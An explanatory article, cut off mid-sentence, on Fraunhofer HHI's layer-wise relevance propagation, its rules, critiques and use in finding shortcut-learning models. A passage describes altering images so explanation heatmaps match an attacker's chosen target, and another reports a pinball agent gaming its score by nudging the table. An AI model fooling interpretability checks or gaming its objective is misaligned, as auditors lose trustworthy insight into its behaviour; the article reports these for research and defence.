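# Fraunhofer HHI's explainable AI group and layer-wise relevance propagation

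## Who are the Berlin researchers, and how does layer-wise relevance propagation work?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out why a trained model gives the answers it does. A neural network that classifies images passes the values of many thousands of pixels through layers of simple arithmetic units (neurons) and returns a score for each category it has learned, with no explanation. A doctor who sees a high score for "tumour" cannot tell whether the network responded to the tissue or to a scratch on the slide. Reading the network's weights does not help much, since there may be millions of them and every layer applies a non-linear function to its inputs.

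Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method, meaning that it scores how much each input or component contributed to a network's output. It passes the output score backward, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs. The share that an input, or a neuron in between, receives is its relevance. A heatmap uses colour to show the relevance of each pixel or word. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015).

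### The group

The first author of that paper, Sebastian Bach, now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin. His publication list at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute in Berlin, includes a 2016 chapter under his earlier name. He and Wojciech Samek head HHI's explainable AI group, which belongs to the AI department that Samek also helps to lead. In March 2026, HHI's team page listed 26 researchers besides the two heads.

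HHI shares the credit for LRP with the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), where Klaus-Robert Müller holds the chair of machine learning and Grégoire Montavon worked in the same group. Alexander Binder, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, was in Singapore by the time Samek, Montavon and colleagues published the overview *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* in 2016. Samek is also a professor at TU Berlin and a fellow of BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, which Müller co-directs.

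The software comes from the same mix of institutions. *The LRP Toolbox for Artificial Neural Networks* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016) released code for networks built in Caffe, an early deep learning framework. *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018), a project led from TU Berlin, gave LRP and several rival methods a single interface for the Keras framework. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), which also had a first author from TU Berlin, presented Zennit, which implements LRP for PyTorch and lets users write their own rules.

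Samek co-edited two collections on the field, *Explainable AI* (2019) and *xxAI – Beyond Explainable AI* (2022). HHI has written white papers with Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and VdTÜV, the association of the country's technical inspection bodies, on auditing AI systems. It also took part in a focus group on AI for health run by two UN agencies, the ITU and the WHO. According to his Fraunhofer HHI profile page, *Wojciech Samek*, he has also worked in the expert group for an ISO/IEC standard on compressing neural networks.

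### Was LRP the first method of its kind?

Systematic methods for explaining neural network decisions existed before LRP, although BIFOLD's July 2025 retrospective, *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, calls LRP "the first systematic approach to explaining the decisions of neural networks". In 2010 David Baehrens, Müller and others explained individual classifications with gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each input changes. Karen Simonyan and colleagues drew gradient maps for deep image networks in 2013. A year later Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a deconvolution method, which projects a network's internal activity back through the layers to the pixels. Each of these methods is a fixed procedure that anyone can run on any image the network accepts, and Alber and colleagues implement all of them alongside LRP.

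LRP was new in that it explains the score itself. A gradient map shows which pixels would change the score if they were altered, and its values do not add up to the score. Bach and colleagues objected that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there. They noted that the deconvolution method was specific to convolutional networks (image networks that slide small filters across the picture) and followed a different principle, sending signals back to the pixels without requiring their total to stay constant. The 2015 paper applied LRP both to neural networks and to an older family of image classifiers. In a short notice advertising its own retrospective, BIFOLD called LRP "one of the first methods", which fits the record better.

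### How relevance moves backward

The rules of LRP reuse numbers that the network has already computed. Each neuron j multiplies each incoming activation xᵢ by a learned weight wᵢⱼ to get the contribution zᵢⱼ = xᵢ·wᵢⱼ. It adds up the contributions and a constant, the bias bⱼ, to get a total zⱼ. Then it applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero.

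After this forward pass, LRP starts at the output. The user picks one output, normally the winning category, though any other category will do, as Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* points out. The relevance of that output equals its score, f(x). Every neuron then sends portions of its relevance down to the neurons that fed it. Bach and colleagues call these portions messages, and the formula that fixes their size is a propagation rule. Their basic rule is:

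Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

In layer-wise relevance propagation, an input that supplied 30% of a neuron's total gets 30% of that neuron's relevance. Each neuron in the lower layer adds up the relevance it receives, and the procedure repeats down to the pixels. Relevance passes through the activation function unchanged, so the function does not need to be smooth or even continuous.

The method is based on conservation of relevance. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values at the end sum to f(x). Pixels with positive relevance count as evidence for the category, and those with negative relevance count as evidence against it. In one of the 2015 experiments, the classifier had learned to detect polygons in images that could also contain circles. Relevance was positive for pixels near polygons, weakly negative for pixels near circles, and close to zero for the empty background.

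In practice, biases make conservation only approximate. The total zⱼ includes a bias bⱼ that no input supplied, so the messages from neuron j sum to Rⱼ·(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) and the bias absorbs the rest. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give programmers a test based on this. If every bias is set to zero, the input relevances should sum exactly to the score.

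A worse problem arises when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9. The total is 0.1, so the basic rule assigns them 100 times and −99 times the neuron's relevance. These still add up to the neuron's relevance, but the heatmap would show two very large opposing values even though the neuron barely responded. Bach and colleagues offered two remedies.

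The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

This keeps the messages bounded, but more relevance is lost because ε absorbs some of it, just as a bias does. If ε is very large, it absorbs all the relevance.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions as two separate pools, with totals zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, where α + β = 1

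Contributions within a pool cannot cancel each other, so the rule needs no stabilizer. The user chooses α and β to set how much weight negative contributions get. With α = 2 and β = −1, inputs that lowered the neuron's activation receive negative relevance, while with α = 1 and β = 0, relevance flows only along positive contributions.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden neurons and no biases:

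- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(2·x₁ − 0.5·x₂) = 1
- output = h₁ + 2·h₂ = 5

The output has relevance 5. Of that, h₁ contributed 3 and h₂ contributed 2, so those are their relevances. The basic rule divides h₁'s relevance in the proportion 1 to 2, which gives x₁ a message of 1 and x₂ a message of 2. The contributions to h₂ were 2 and −1, which total 1, so under the same rule x₁ gets (2/1)·2 = 4 and x₂ gets (−1/1)·2 = −2. The relevance of x₁ is therefore 1 + 4 = 5, and that of x₂ is 2 − 2 = 0.

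Gradient times input, a simple method that multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to that input, gives the same answer. The slopes here are 5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The two methods agree because the basic rule reduces to gradient times input in any network made of linear layers and ReLU.

If relevance passes only along positive contributions, nothing changes at h₁. At h₂, all of the relevance, 2, goes to x₁ because x₂'s contribution is negative. In total, x₁ receives a relevance of 3 and x₂ receives 2.

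The later gamma rule adds γ times the positive contributions to both the numerator and the denominator. It equals the basic rule when γ = 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule (same as gradient times input) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Positive contributions only | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 at h₁ and h₂ | 2.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |

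The first three rows all satisfy conservation, but they differ in whether x₂ receives any relevance. Experiments on the network support more than one answer. The output is still 5 when x₂ is set to zero, which supports the first row. But when x₁ is set to zero instead, x₂ alone produces an output of 2, which supports the third. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order of switching the inputs on, assigns 4 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. When inputs interact, x₂'s contribution can reasonably be defined in several ways, and choosing a propagation rule means choosing among them.

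The 2015 paper defines LRP as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can meet. It includes an example of a bad one, a rule for a linear classifier that satisfies conservation but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so that no input can count as evidence against it. Later work narrowed the choice with theory, chiefly deep Taylor decomposition, which derives rules from local approximations of each neuron. Working conventions also guide the choice. For example, one of Zennit's ready-made settings uses the epsilon rule for densely connected layers, the gamma rule for convolutional layers and a special rule for the first layer, where the pixels enter. Anders and colleagues say that LRP gives excellent results when users follow the recommended guidelines. This also means that the name "LRP" does not specify a heatmap unless the rules are given too.

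### What transformers require

The rules so far assume that a neuron adds up weighted inputs. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use three operations that don't fit this assumption. Two are in the attention head, the transformer's central component, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words). The head computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares queries with keys to get matching scores, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value by its attention weight and adds up the results. The first difficult operation is the softmax, and the second is the multiplication, because both the weights and the values depend on the input. The third is in the normalization layer, which divides activations by a measure of their spread.

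*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin, works out what happens if one uses plain gradient times input instead. In the attention head, conservation fails whenever the matching scores vary together with the token values, which is likely because the model computes one from the other. In the normalization layer, conservation always fails, and almost no relevance is preserved for ordinary activations. The preserved fraction is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

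They solved this by treating the attention weights and the normalization factor as constants while computing the explanation. Attention and normalization then become linear layers, so the old rules apply. In code, this takes only a few calls to block the gradient through those constants, followed by ordinary gradient times input.

The drawback of treating attention weights as constants is that no relevance flows back through queries and keys. Suppose a head copies information from the word "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are". The word "keys" receives relevance for that information, but whatever made the head attend to "keys" rather than "cabinet" receives none through that head.

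In *AttnLRP* (2024), a paper led from HHI, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues set out to explain that part too. Like Ali and colleagues, they pass relevance unchanged through the division in normalization, but they derive this rule from a Taylor expansion, whereas Ali and colleagues had proposed it as a practical fix. The two methods differ in how they treat the attention head.

For products, AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the factors. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the product, 2, carries relevance 2. AttnLRP assigns 1 to each factor. Gradient times input would assign 2 to each, for a total of 4, and treating the attention weight as a constant would assign all 2 to the value. Achtibat and colleagues show that the equal split also follows from the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.

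The attention weights now hold relevance, which has to travel back through the softmax to the matching scores. If sᵢ is the i-th attention weight, R′ᵢ its relevance and xᵢ the score behind it, the rule is:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

This is gradient times input for that one operation, and it does not conserve relevance among the inputs. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give attention weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2·(1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second receives zero, so about three quarters of the relevance is lost. If both scores were zero, all of it would be lost.

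Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance. A softmax whose N inputs are all zero still outputs 1/N for each, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. They regard that part as a hidden bias that rightly absorbs relevance. Forcing all the relevance back onto the scores can also assign relevance to an input whose value is zero, which makes the next rule divide by zero. In an example with a passage about Mount Everest, two earlier methods that enforced conservation produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP and constant attention stayed between −4 and 4.

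The defence seems sound within its limits, but it changes what a user can expect. The 2015 paper counts a bias as one more neuron, so total relevance is conserved, but the relevance of the words on the heatmap no longer adds up to the score. Arras and colleagues, also at HHI, state that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance between the layer's outputs and inputs. Treating attention as constant preserves the total better but doesn't explain why the head attended to particular words. AttnLRP tries to explain this, although it preserves less of the total, and the AttnLRP paper reports that its explanations match model behaviour better in its tests. The method takes on the order of one forward and one backward pass, while methods that alter one token at a time need a separate run for each.

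Neither set of rules covers every transformer. *Revisiting LRP*, a paper from 2025, argues that earlier LRP variants overlook positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position, and therefore violate conservation. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) studied image transformers that merge neighbouring patches as they go deeper, an operation for which AttnLRP has no rule. When they extended AttnLRP to five such models in the obvious way, relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The heatmaps still highlighted the right object, because a map whose values sum to zero still has a brightest spot. For their own method, they added rules for the missing operations and returned to a conservation-preserving rule, CP-LRP, inside the attention heads. CP-LRP is Achtibat and colleagues' name for the constant-attention approach.

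## Do the relevance scores show what the model relied on?

A heatmap can highlight the right object and still misrepresent what the network relied on. The important property is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model used. Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody knows in advance what a trained network uses. One approach is to derive the propagation rules mathematically, so that they are correct by construction. The other is to test the finished heatmaps experimentally.

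### Can theory settle the rules?

Bach and colleagues had picked their rules mostly by heuristics. Conservation alone could not justify the rules, since even a method that assigns the entire score to the first pixel satisfies it. Montavon, Bach and colleagues, mainly from TU Berlin and HHI, tried to justify them in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015; journal version 2017).

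Their alternative starts from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus its slope times the distance moved. If the score is zero at the reference point x̃, the slope terms have to account for all of f(x), and each pixel p has its own term:

Rₚ = (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

For a photograph of a building, a good reference point x̃ would be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Searching for such an image is slow and may fail, so Montavon and colleagues expand each neuron separately. A neuron's reference point can be any set of inputs at which its output just reaches zero.

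The trouble is that there are many such sets. Take the neuron h₂ = ReLU(2·x₁ − 0.5·x₂) from the small network in the previous section, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and an output of 1:

| Reference point (x₁, x₂) | Resulting rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Basic rule | 2 | −1 |
| (0.5, 2) | Positive contributions only | 1 | 0 |
| (0.53, 2.12), the nearest | Squared weights | 0.94 | 0.06 |

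The relevances add up to 1 in every row. Montavon and colleagues choose a reference point based on the values the inputs can take. If the inputs can be any real number, they use the nearest point. If the inputs cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, they search only among non-negative values, which leads to the positive-only rule. They use a separate rule for pixels with a fixed minimum and maximum.

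Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that this leaves the result underdetermined. They work at Freie Universität Berlin, outside the groups that developed LRP. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, within which the slope stays the same. The expansion is reliable only if the reference point lies in the same region as the input, and they prove that applying it layer by layer does not enlarge that region.

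If the reference points don't move when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the network's gradient times the distance from the reference point. This is closely related to gradient times input, which deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on. If the reference points move with the input, how fast they move affects the calculation one layer further down. The theory doesn't limit that speed, so a suitable choice of reference points could justify any heatmap.

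Sixt and Landgraf also checked where the reference points fall in practice, using a small untrained network and 1,000 random inputs. The theory requires every reference point to have the same gradient as the input, but with the gamma rule only 38.7% did.

This is a strong objection to the derivation, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps are bad, because a rule can work well even if no theorem singles it out. If the theory permits any heatmap, though, it gives no reason to trust LRP in advance, and the case for the method has to come from experiments. A 2022 overview that Samek co-wrote still listed LRP's "theoretical underpinning" among its main advantages.

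### Deleting pixels

The standard experiment is pixel-flipping. Bach and colleagues used it on black-and-white images, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to photographs in a study whose journal version appeared in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for the predicted category and rank blocks of 9 × 9 pixels by relevance.
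2. Replace the pixels in the top block with random values and record the new score.
3. Move on to the next block, leaving the earlier ones scrambled, and continue for 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image.
4. Average the drop in score over all steps and all images.

In symbols, with x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k replacements and L for the number of steps, the result for one image is:

1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

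A large value means that the heatmap ranked the important blocks first. Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, repeated it ten times, and compared LRP with gradient maps, the deconvolution method and a random order. LRP had the largest drop on all three collections, and deconvolution came second. On one collection, the gradient maps did worse than the random order.

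All five authors had also co-written the original LRP paper, so this was not an independent test. As a precaution, they used other researchers' classifiers unchanged and kept the LRP settings from the earlier paper instead of tuning them.

The more serious weakness of the test is that a photograph with patches of random noise is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score may fall even if the patches covered nothing important. A common fix is to run the deletion twice, once from the most relevant input down and once from the least relevant up, and report the gap between the two curves. Both runs damage the image, so some of the effect of the damage cancels out.

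### Tests with a known answer

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), by Arras, Osman and Samek, all at HHI, tests relevance scores without altering images. It uses computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about the scenes, such as what colour a particular cube is. The program that generates the questions also records which objects each one concerns, so it can mark the pixels where the relevance ought to be. The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions with a single target object and 100,000 complex ones.

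The comparison of ten methods uses two scores. One is the share of positive relevance that falls on the target. The other is how many of the n top-ranked pixels lie inside the target, where n is the number of pixels the target contains. LRP with the positive-only rule was among the methods that found the target particularly well.

The benchmark assumes that the network uses the same parts of the image that a person would need. This is more plausible here than for photographs, where a classifier may recognize a cow by the grass, because the background is empty. But a network could still use a neighbouring object, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would score lower.

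Since each test misses something, it makes sense to run several. Quantus, a toolkit that Anna Hedström, Leander Weber and colleagues at TU Berlin, HHI and elsewhere described in 2023, gathers more than two dozen measures in one library. They cover faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, sensitivity to randomization, and formal axioms. This makes comparisons easier to repeat and makes it harder to report only the flattering measure. Users still have to judge which measure is right, and some are poor. In their 2025 comparison on language models, Arras and colleagues tried a measure based on the assumption that the correct words should have positive relevance and all other words zero or negative relevance. The best method scored between 0.50 and 0.61, and random numbers scored 0.50.

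### Inputs that carry no signal

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2018), by Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Kristof Schütt, Müller and other researchers at Google and TU Berlin, makes a different criticism using an example with two inputs. Suppose x₁ contains a signal plus some noise, and x₂ contains only the same noise. A linear model can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 5, the inputs are 7 and 5 and the output is 2. The basic LRP rule assigns 7 to x₁ and −5 to x₂, even though x₂ holds no information about the signal.

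PatternNet and PatternAttribution use the training data to estimate how each input varies with the signal. In this example, only x₁ varies with the signal, so PatternAttribution assigns 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. In terms of deep Taylor decomposition, it learns the reference points from data.

The model does rely on x₂, since setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 2 to 7. LRP's scores of 7 and −5 are therefore a defensible account of the model. But they are wrong about where the signal is, and a doctor who read the −5 as evidence against a disease would be misled. Researchers who use heatmaps to learn about the world, and not only about a model, have more reason to worry about this example.

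### The dispute over randomized networks

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Some popular methods, notably guided backpropagation, which is related to deconvolution, still produced much the same heatmaps.

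Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf made a mathematical argument against LRP in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). Under the positive-only rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A product of many such matrices quickly approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into the same pattern, differing only in scale.

Suppose a toy network has two neurons per layer, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split after three layers is 50.4% left and 49.6% right. If it all starts on the right, the split is 49.6% left and 50.4% right. The starting side represents the category to be explained, so the final scores barely depend on that category.

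In the CLEVR-XAI paper, Arras and colleagues at HHI argued in response that we should expect an ordinary image classifier to produce similar heatmaps for different categories, because it detects all the important features in the picture and separates the categories only in the last layer. They also suspected that the collapse mattered mainly in extremely deep networks, since the positive-only rule had done so well on their benchmark.

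Sixt and Landgraf then tested this directly by training the same type of network to 93.5% accuracy and comparing 1,000 heatmaps from the positive-only rule. The relevance moved to other objects when the question changed, but the heatmaps looked the same for different answers to the same question. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the network's design, which feeds the question in after the image layers and trains the two parts together, so that regions of the image that match the question become more active. A heatmap could therefore highlight the right object and pass the benchmark without explaining why the network answered "cube" and not "sphere".

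Another answer is to mix rules. Maximilian Kohlbrenner and colleagues, including Samek and Lapuschkin, reported in 2020 that the heatmaps do change with the category if only the convolutional layers use the positive-only rule and the densely connected layers use a rule that allows negative relevance. Sixt and Landgraf accept this but consider it a partial fix. They argue that the pattern stays fixed within the convolutional layers, and that the upper layers can only make coarse regions of it brighter or darker.

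The most direct reply came in 2023 from Alexander Binder, Leander Weber and colleagues, again including Lapuschkin, Montavon, Müller and Samek. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* criticizes the test on two grounds. First, heatmaps of pure noise can score very well on it because they differ every time. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the activations below them unchanged. A channel with large activations will probably still contribute strongly to the randomized network's output, so a faithful heatmap should still partly resemble the original.

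Those points are good reasons not to rank methods by randomization tests, but they do not explain away the result of the experiment with the changed answer, which left every weight unchanged. That experiment shows that the positive-only rule, applied throughout a network, is a poor way to explain why one category won over another. The basic rule, which lets negative relevance through, does not have the same defect.

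### Heatmaps that an attacker can choose

One of the more damaging results came from TU Berlin itself. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Maximilian Alber and colleagues, including Müller, showed that tiny changes to an image can produce almost any heatmap. They picked a target heatmap and adjusted the pixels step by step to bring the image's heatmap closer to it, while penalizing any change in the network's output. The altered image looked the same to a person and the network gave nearly the same scores, but the heatmap now matched the target. The attack worked on LRP as well as on gradient methods.

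They blame curvature. A network's output can stay level while its slope swings round sharply from one point to the next, and explanations depend on the slope. Their remedy is to compute the explanation with a smoother activation function in place of ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

A small β rounds off the kink in ReLU and makes the heatmap harder to manipulate, but the heatmap then describes a slightly different network from the one in use. A very large β brings the kink back. The attack matters a great deal to an auditor who receives the images from the company under audit, but it may never matter to an engineer debugging a model on ordinary images.

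### Measurements on transformers

For transformers, the main choice is between CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants, and AttnLRP. In HHI's tests, AttnLRP outperformed CP-LRP and several methods based on attention or gradients, but results from later comparisons are more mixed.

In their 2025 test, Arras and colleagues had a language model choose between a singular and a plural verb, where the correct evidence is the verb's subject. They explained the difference between the two verbs' scores on a dataset of about 29,000 sentences, using only the cases the model got right. The main competing method was ALTI-Logit, which follows contributions along a transformer's residual connections, the paths that carry each token's representation past a layer. The table shows the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

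| Model | AttnLRP | Constant attention | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.775 | 0.688 | – | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT large | 0.641 | 0.560 | – | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.779 | 0.823 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.885 | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

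AttnLRP clearly performs best on Llama but not on GPT-2, where even the older constant-attention version does better. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the architectures share most of their components. They all have ties to HHI, but they were fair to competing methods. They corrected an error in an earlier benchmark that had made ALTI-Logit look much worse on GPT-2 than it is. As with CLEVR-XAI, the test assumes that the model used the evidence a grammarian would use.

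*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is more critical, and its authors have no Berlin affiliations. Leave-one-out removes a single word and measures how much the model's score changes. For a BERT model on short film-review sentences, the correlation between relevance and leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for constant attention. On longer reviews, it was 0.25 and 0.26. The researchers suspect that the softmax rule contributes to the disagreement, because switching it off in the middle and later layers improved the agreement most.

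They also prove that AttnLRP can give different relevances for the same function. For example, if a network computes 2 · 3 · 4 = 24 by multiplying the first two numbers first, the equal split assigns 6 to each of them and 12 to the last. If it multiplies the last two first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. In a small network with simplified attention, relevances from two equivalent orders of multiplication had a correlation of only 0.79. Standard attention can't be tested directly in this way because it has a softmax between the two products.

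The low correlations with leave-one-out are weak evidence that LRP is unfaithful, though the dependence on the order of multiplication is a real flaw. Leave-one-out handles redundancy poorly. If a review calls a film both "brilliant" and "superb", removing either word alone may change very little. You et al. also ran deletion tests in both directions, and leave-one-out did worse than LRP. On the longer reviews, the gap between the two curves was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for constant attention. On the short sentences, the three were close, at 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79.

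*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025), from the University of Waterloo, provides some outside support. It rebuilds LRP from rules for 47 basic operations, so it needs no architecture-specific code. On a question-answering dataset, the paper reports top-1 attribution accuracy of 93.7% for one model and 95.1% for another. This metric checks the most relevant token against the answer. On an image network, the new version scored 1.77 in a two-way deletion test, against 1.69 for a specialized LRP implementation. This comparison is between versions of LRP, so it provides little evidence about rival methods.

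The newest measurements come from biology. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied models that read which genes are active in a cell and used them to predict the cell's type. The first author is at TU Berlin and BIFOLD and did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, where all the other authors are based. They deleted genes in both orders and measured the gap between the curves. Higher numbers are better, and a random ranking scored close to zero on every model:

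| Method | Cell2Sentence (Pythia 410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma 2 2B) | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |

Both versions of LRP beat every other method on all three models, though neither version was the best on all three. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, came close on the first model and failed on the other two. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used this test to pick LRP's rules for each model, which gives LRP some advantage.

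They also compared relevance with the effect of removing an input. A second model predicted how cells respond when a gene is disturbed, and they removed the input that identifies the gene. The resulting changes in the output had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the relevance LRP had assigned to that input. But the cells came from a simulation with a known network of gene interactions, and relevance recovered that network much less well than the simulated measurements did. The model's own predictions fell short by a similar amount, so a heatmap could accurately show what this model relied on and still be a poor guide to the biology.

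## How are models that succeed by shortcuts found and corrected?

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, until a 1907 investigation found that he was picking up the answers from his examiner's body language. Machine learning researchers now call it Clever Hans behaviour when a model gets the right answers by using a feature that only happens to accompany them in the data.

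Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same accidental features.

### The horse classifier

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a joint HHI and TU Berlin paper. The paper compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of the image statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. They looked about equally good at recognizing horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

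In the LRP heatmaps, the network's relevance fell on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell mostly on the lower left corner, where a small tag credited the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags, though the collection had been a benchmark for years.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These tests are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they don't depend on LRP being faithful, though LRP was useful for choosing which edit to try.

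The classifier used other shortcuts besides the tag. Many of the other horse photographs came from riding competitions, and in those it relied on the hurdles. It recognized boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. The classifier's design may partly explain these shortcuts. It divides each picture into fixed areas and describes each area separately, so a tag that always sits in the same corner is easy to learn.

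The same paper describes a case that is harder to judge. A network trained to play an Atari pinball game scored far above human players, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch without ever triggering the tilt penalty. This is a sensible way to maximize the score, and it is a fault only if the designers wanted something else, which a heatmap can't show.

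### Searching a whole class at once

Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, with stronger links for closer matches.
4. Use the resulting graph to work out how many clusters there are.
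5. Have a person inspect the clusters, especially the unusual ones.

Step 4 uses the eigenvalues of the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S holds the strengths of the links between heatmaps and D holds the total strength of each heatmap's links. L has one eigenvalue of zero for every group of heatmaps with no links to the rest. For example, four heatmaps that form two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second one indicates two clusters. Weak links between the pairs would lift the second eigenvalue slightly above zero, but the jump would remain.

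SpRAy found four clusters in the horse pictures: horses with riders, hurdles and similar surroundings, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. It also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed to be the sound model. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue border, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without spotting this shortcut.

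ImageNet's 1,000 categories produce too many clusterings to check one by one. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) therefore ranked the categories by how cleanly their heatmaps separate into clusters in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, another joint TU Berlin and HHI paper. This led them to a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.

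SpRAy can miss shortcuts in several ways:

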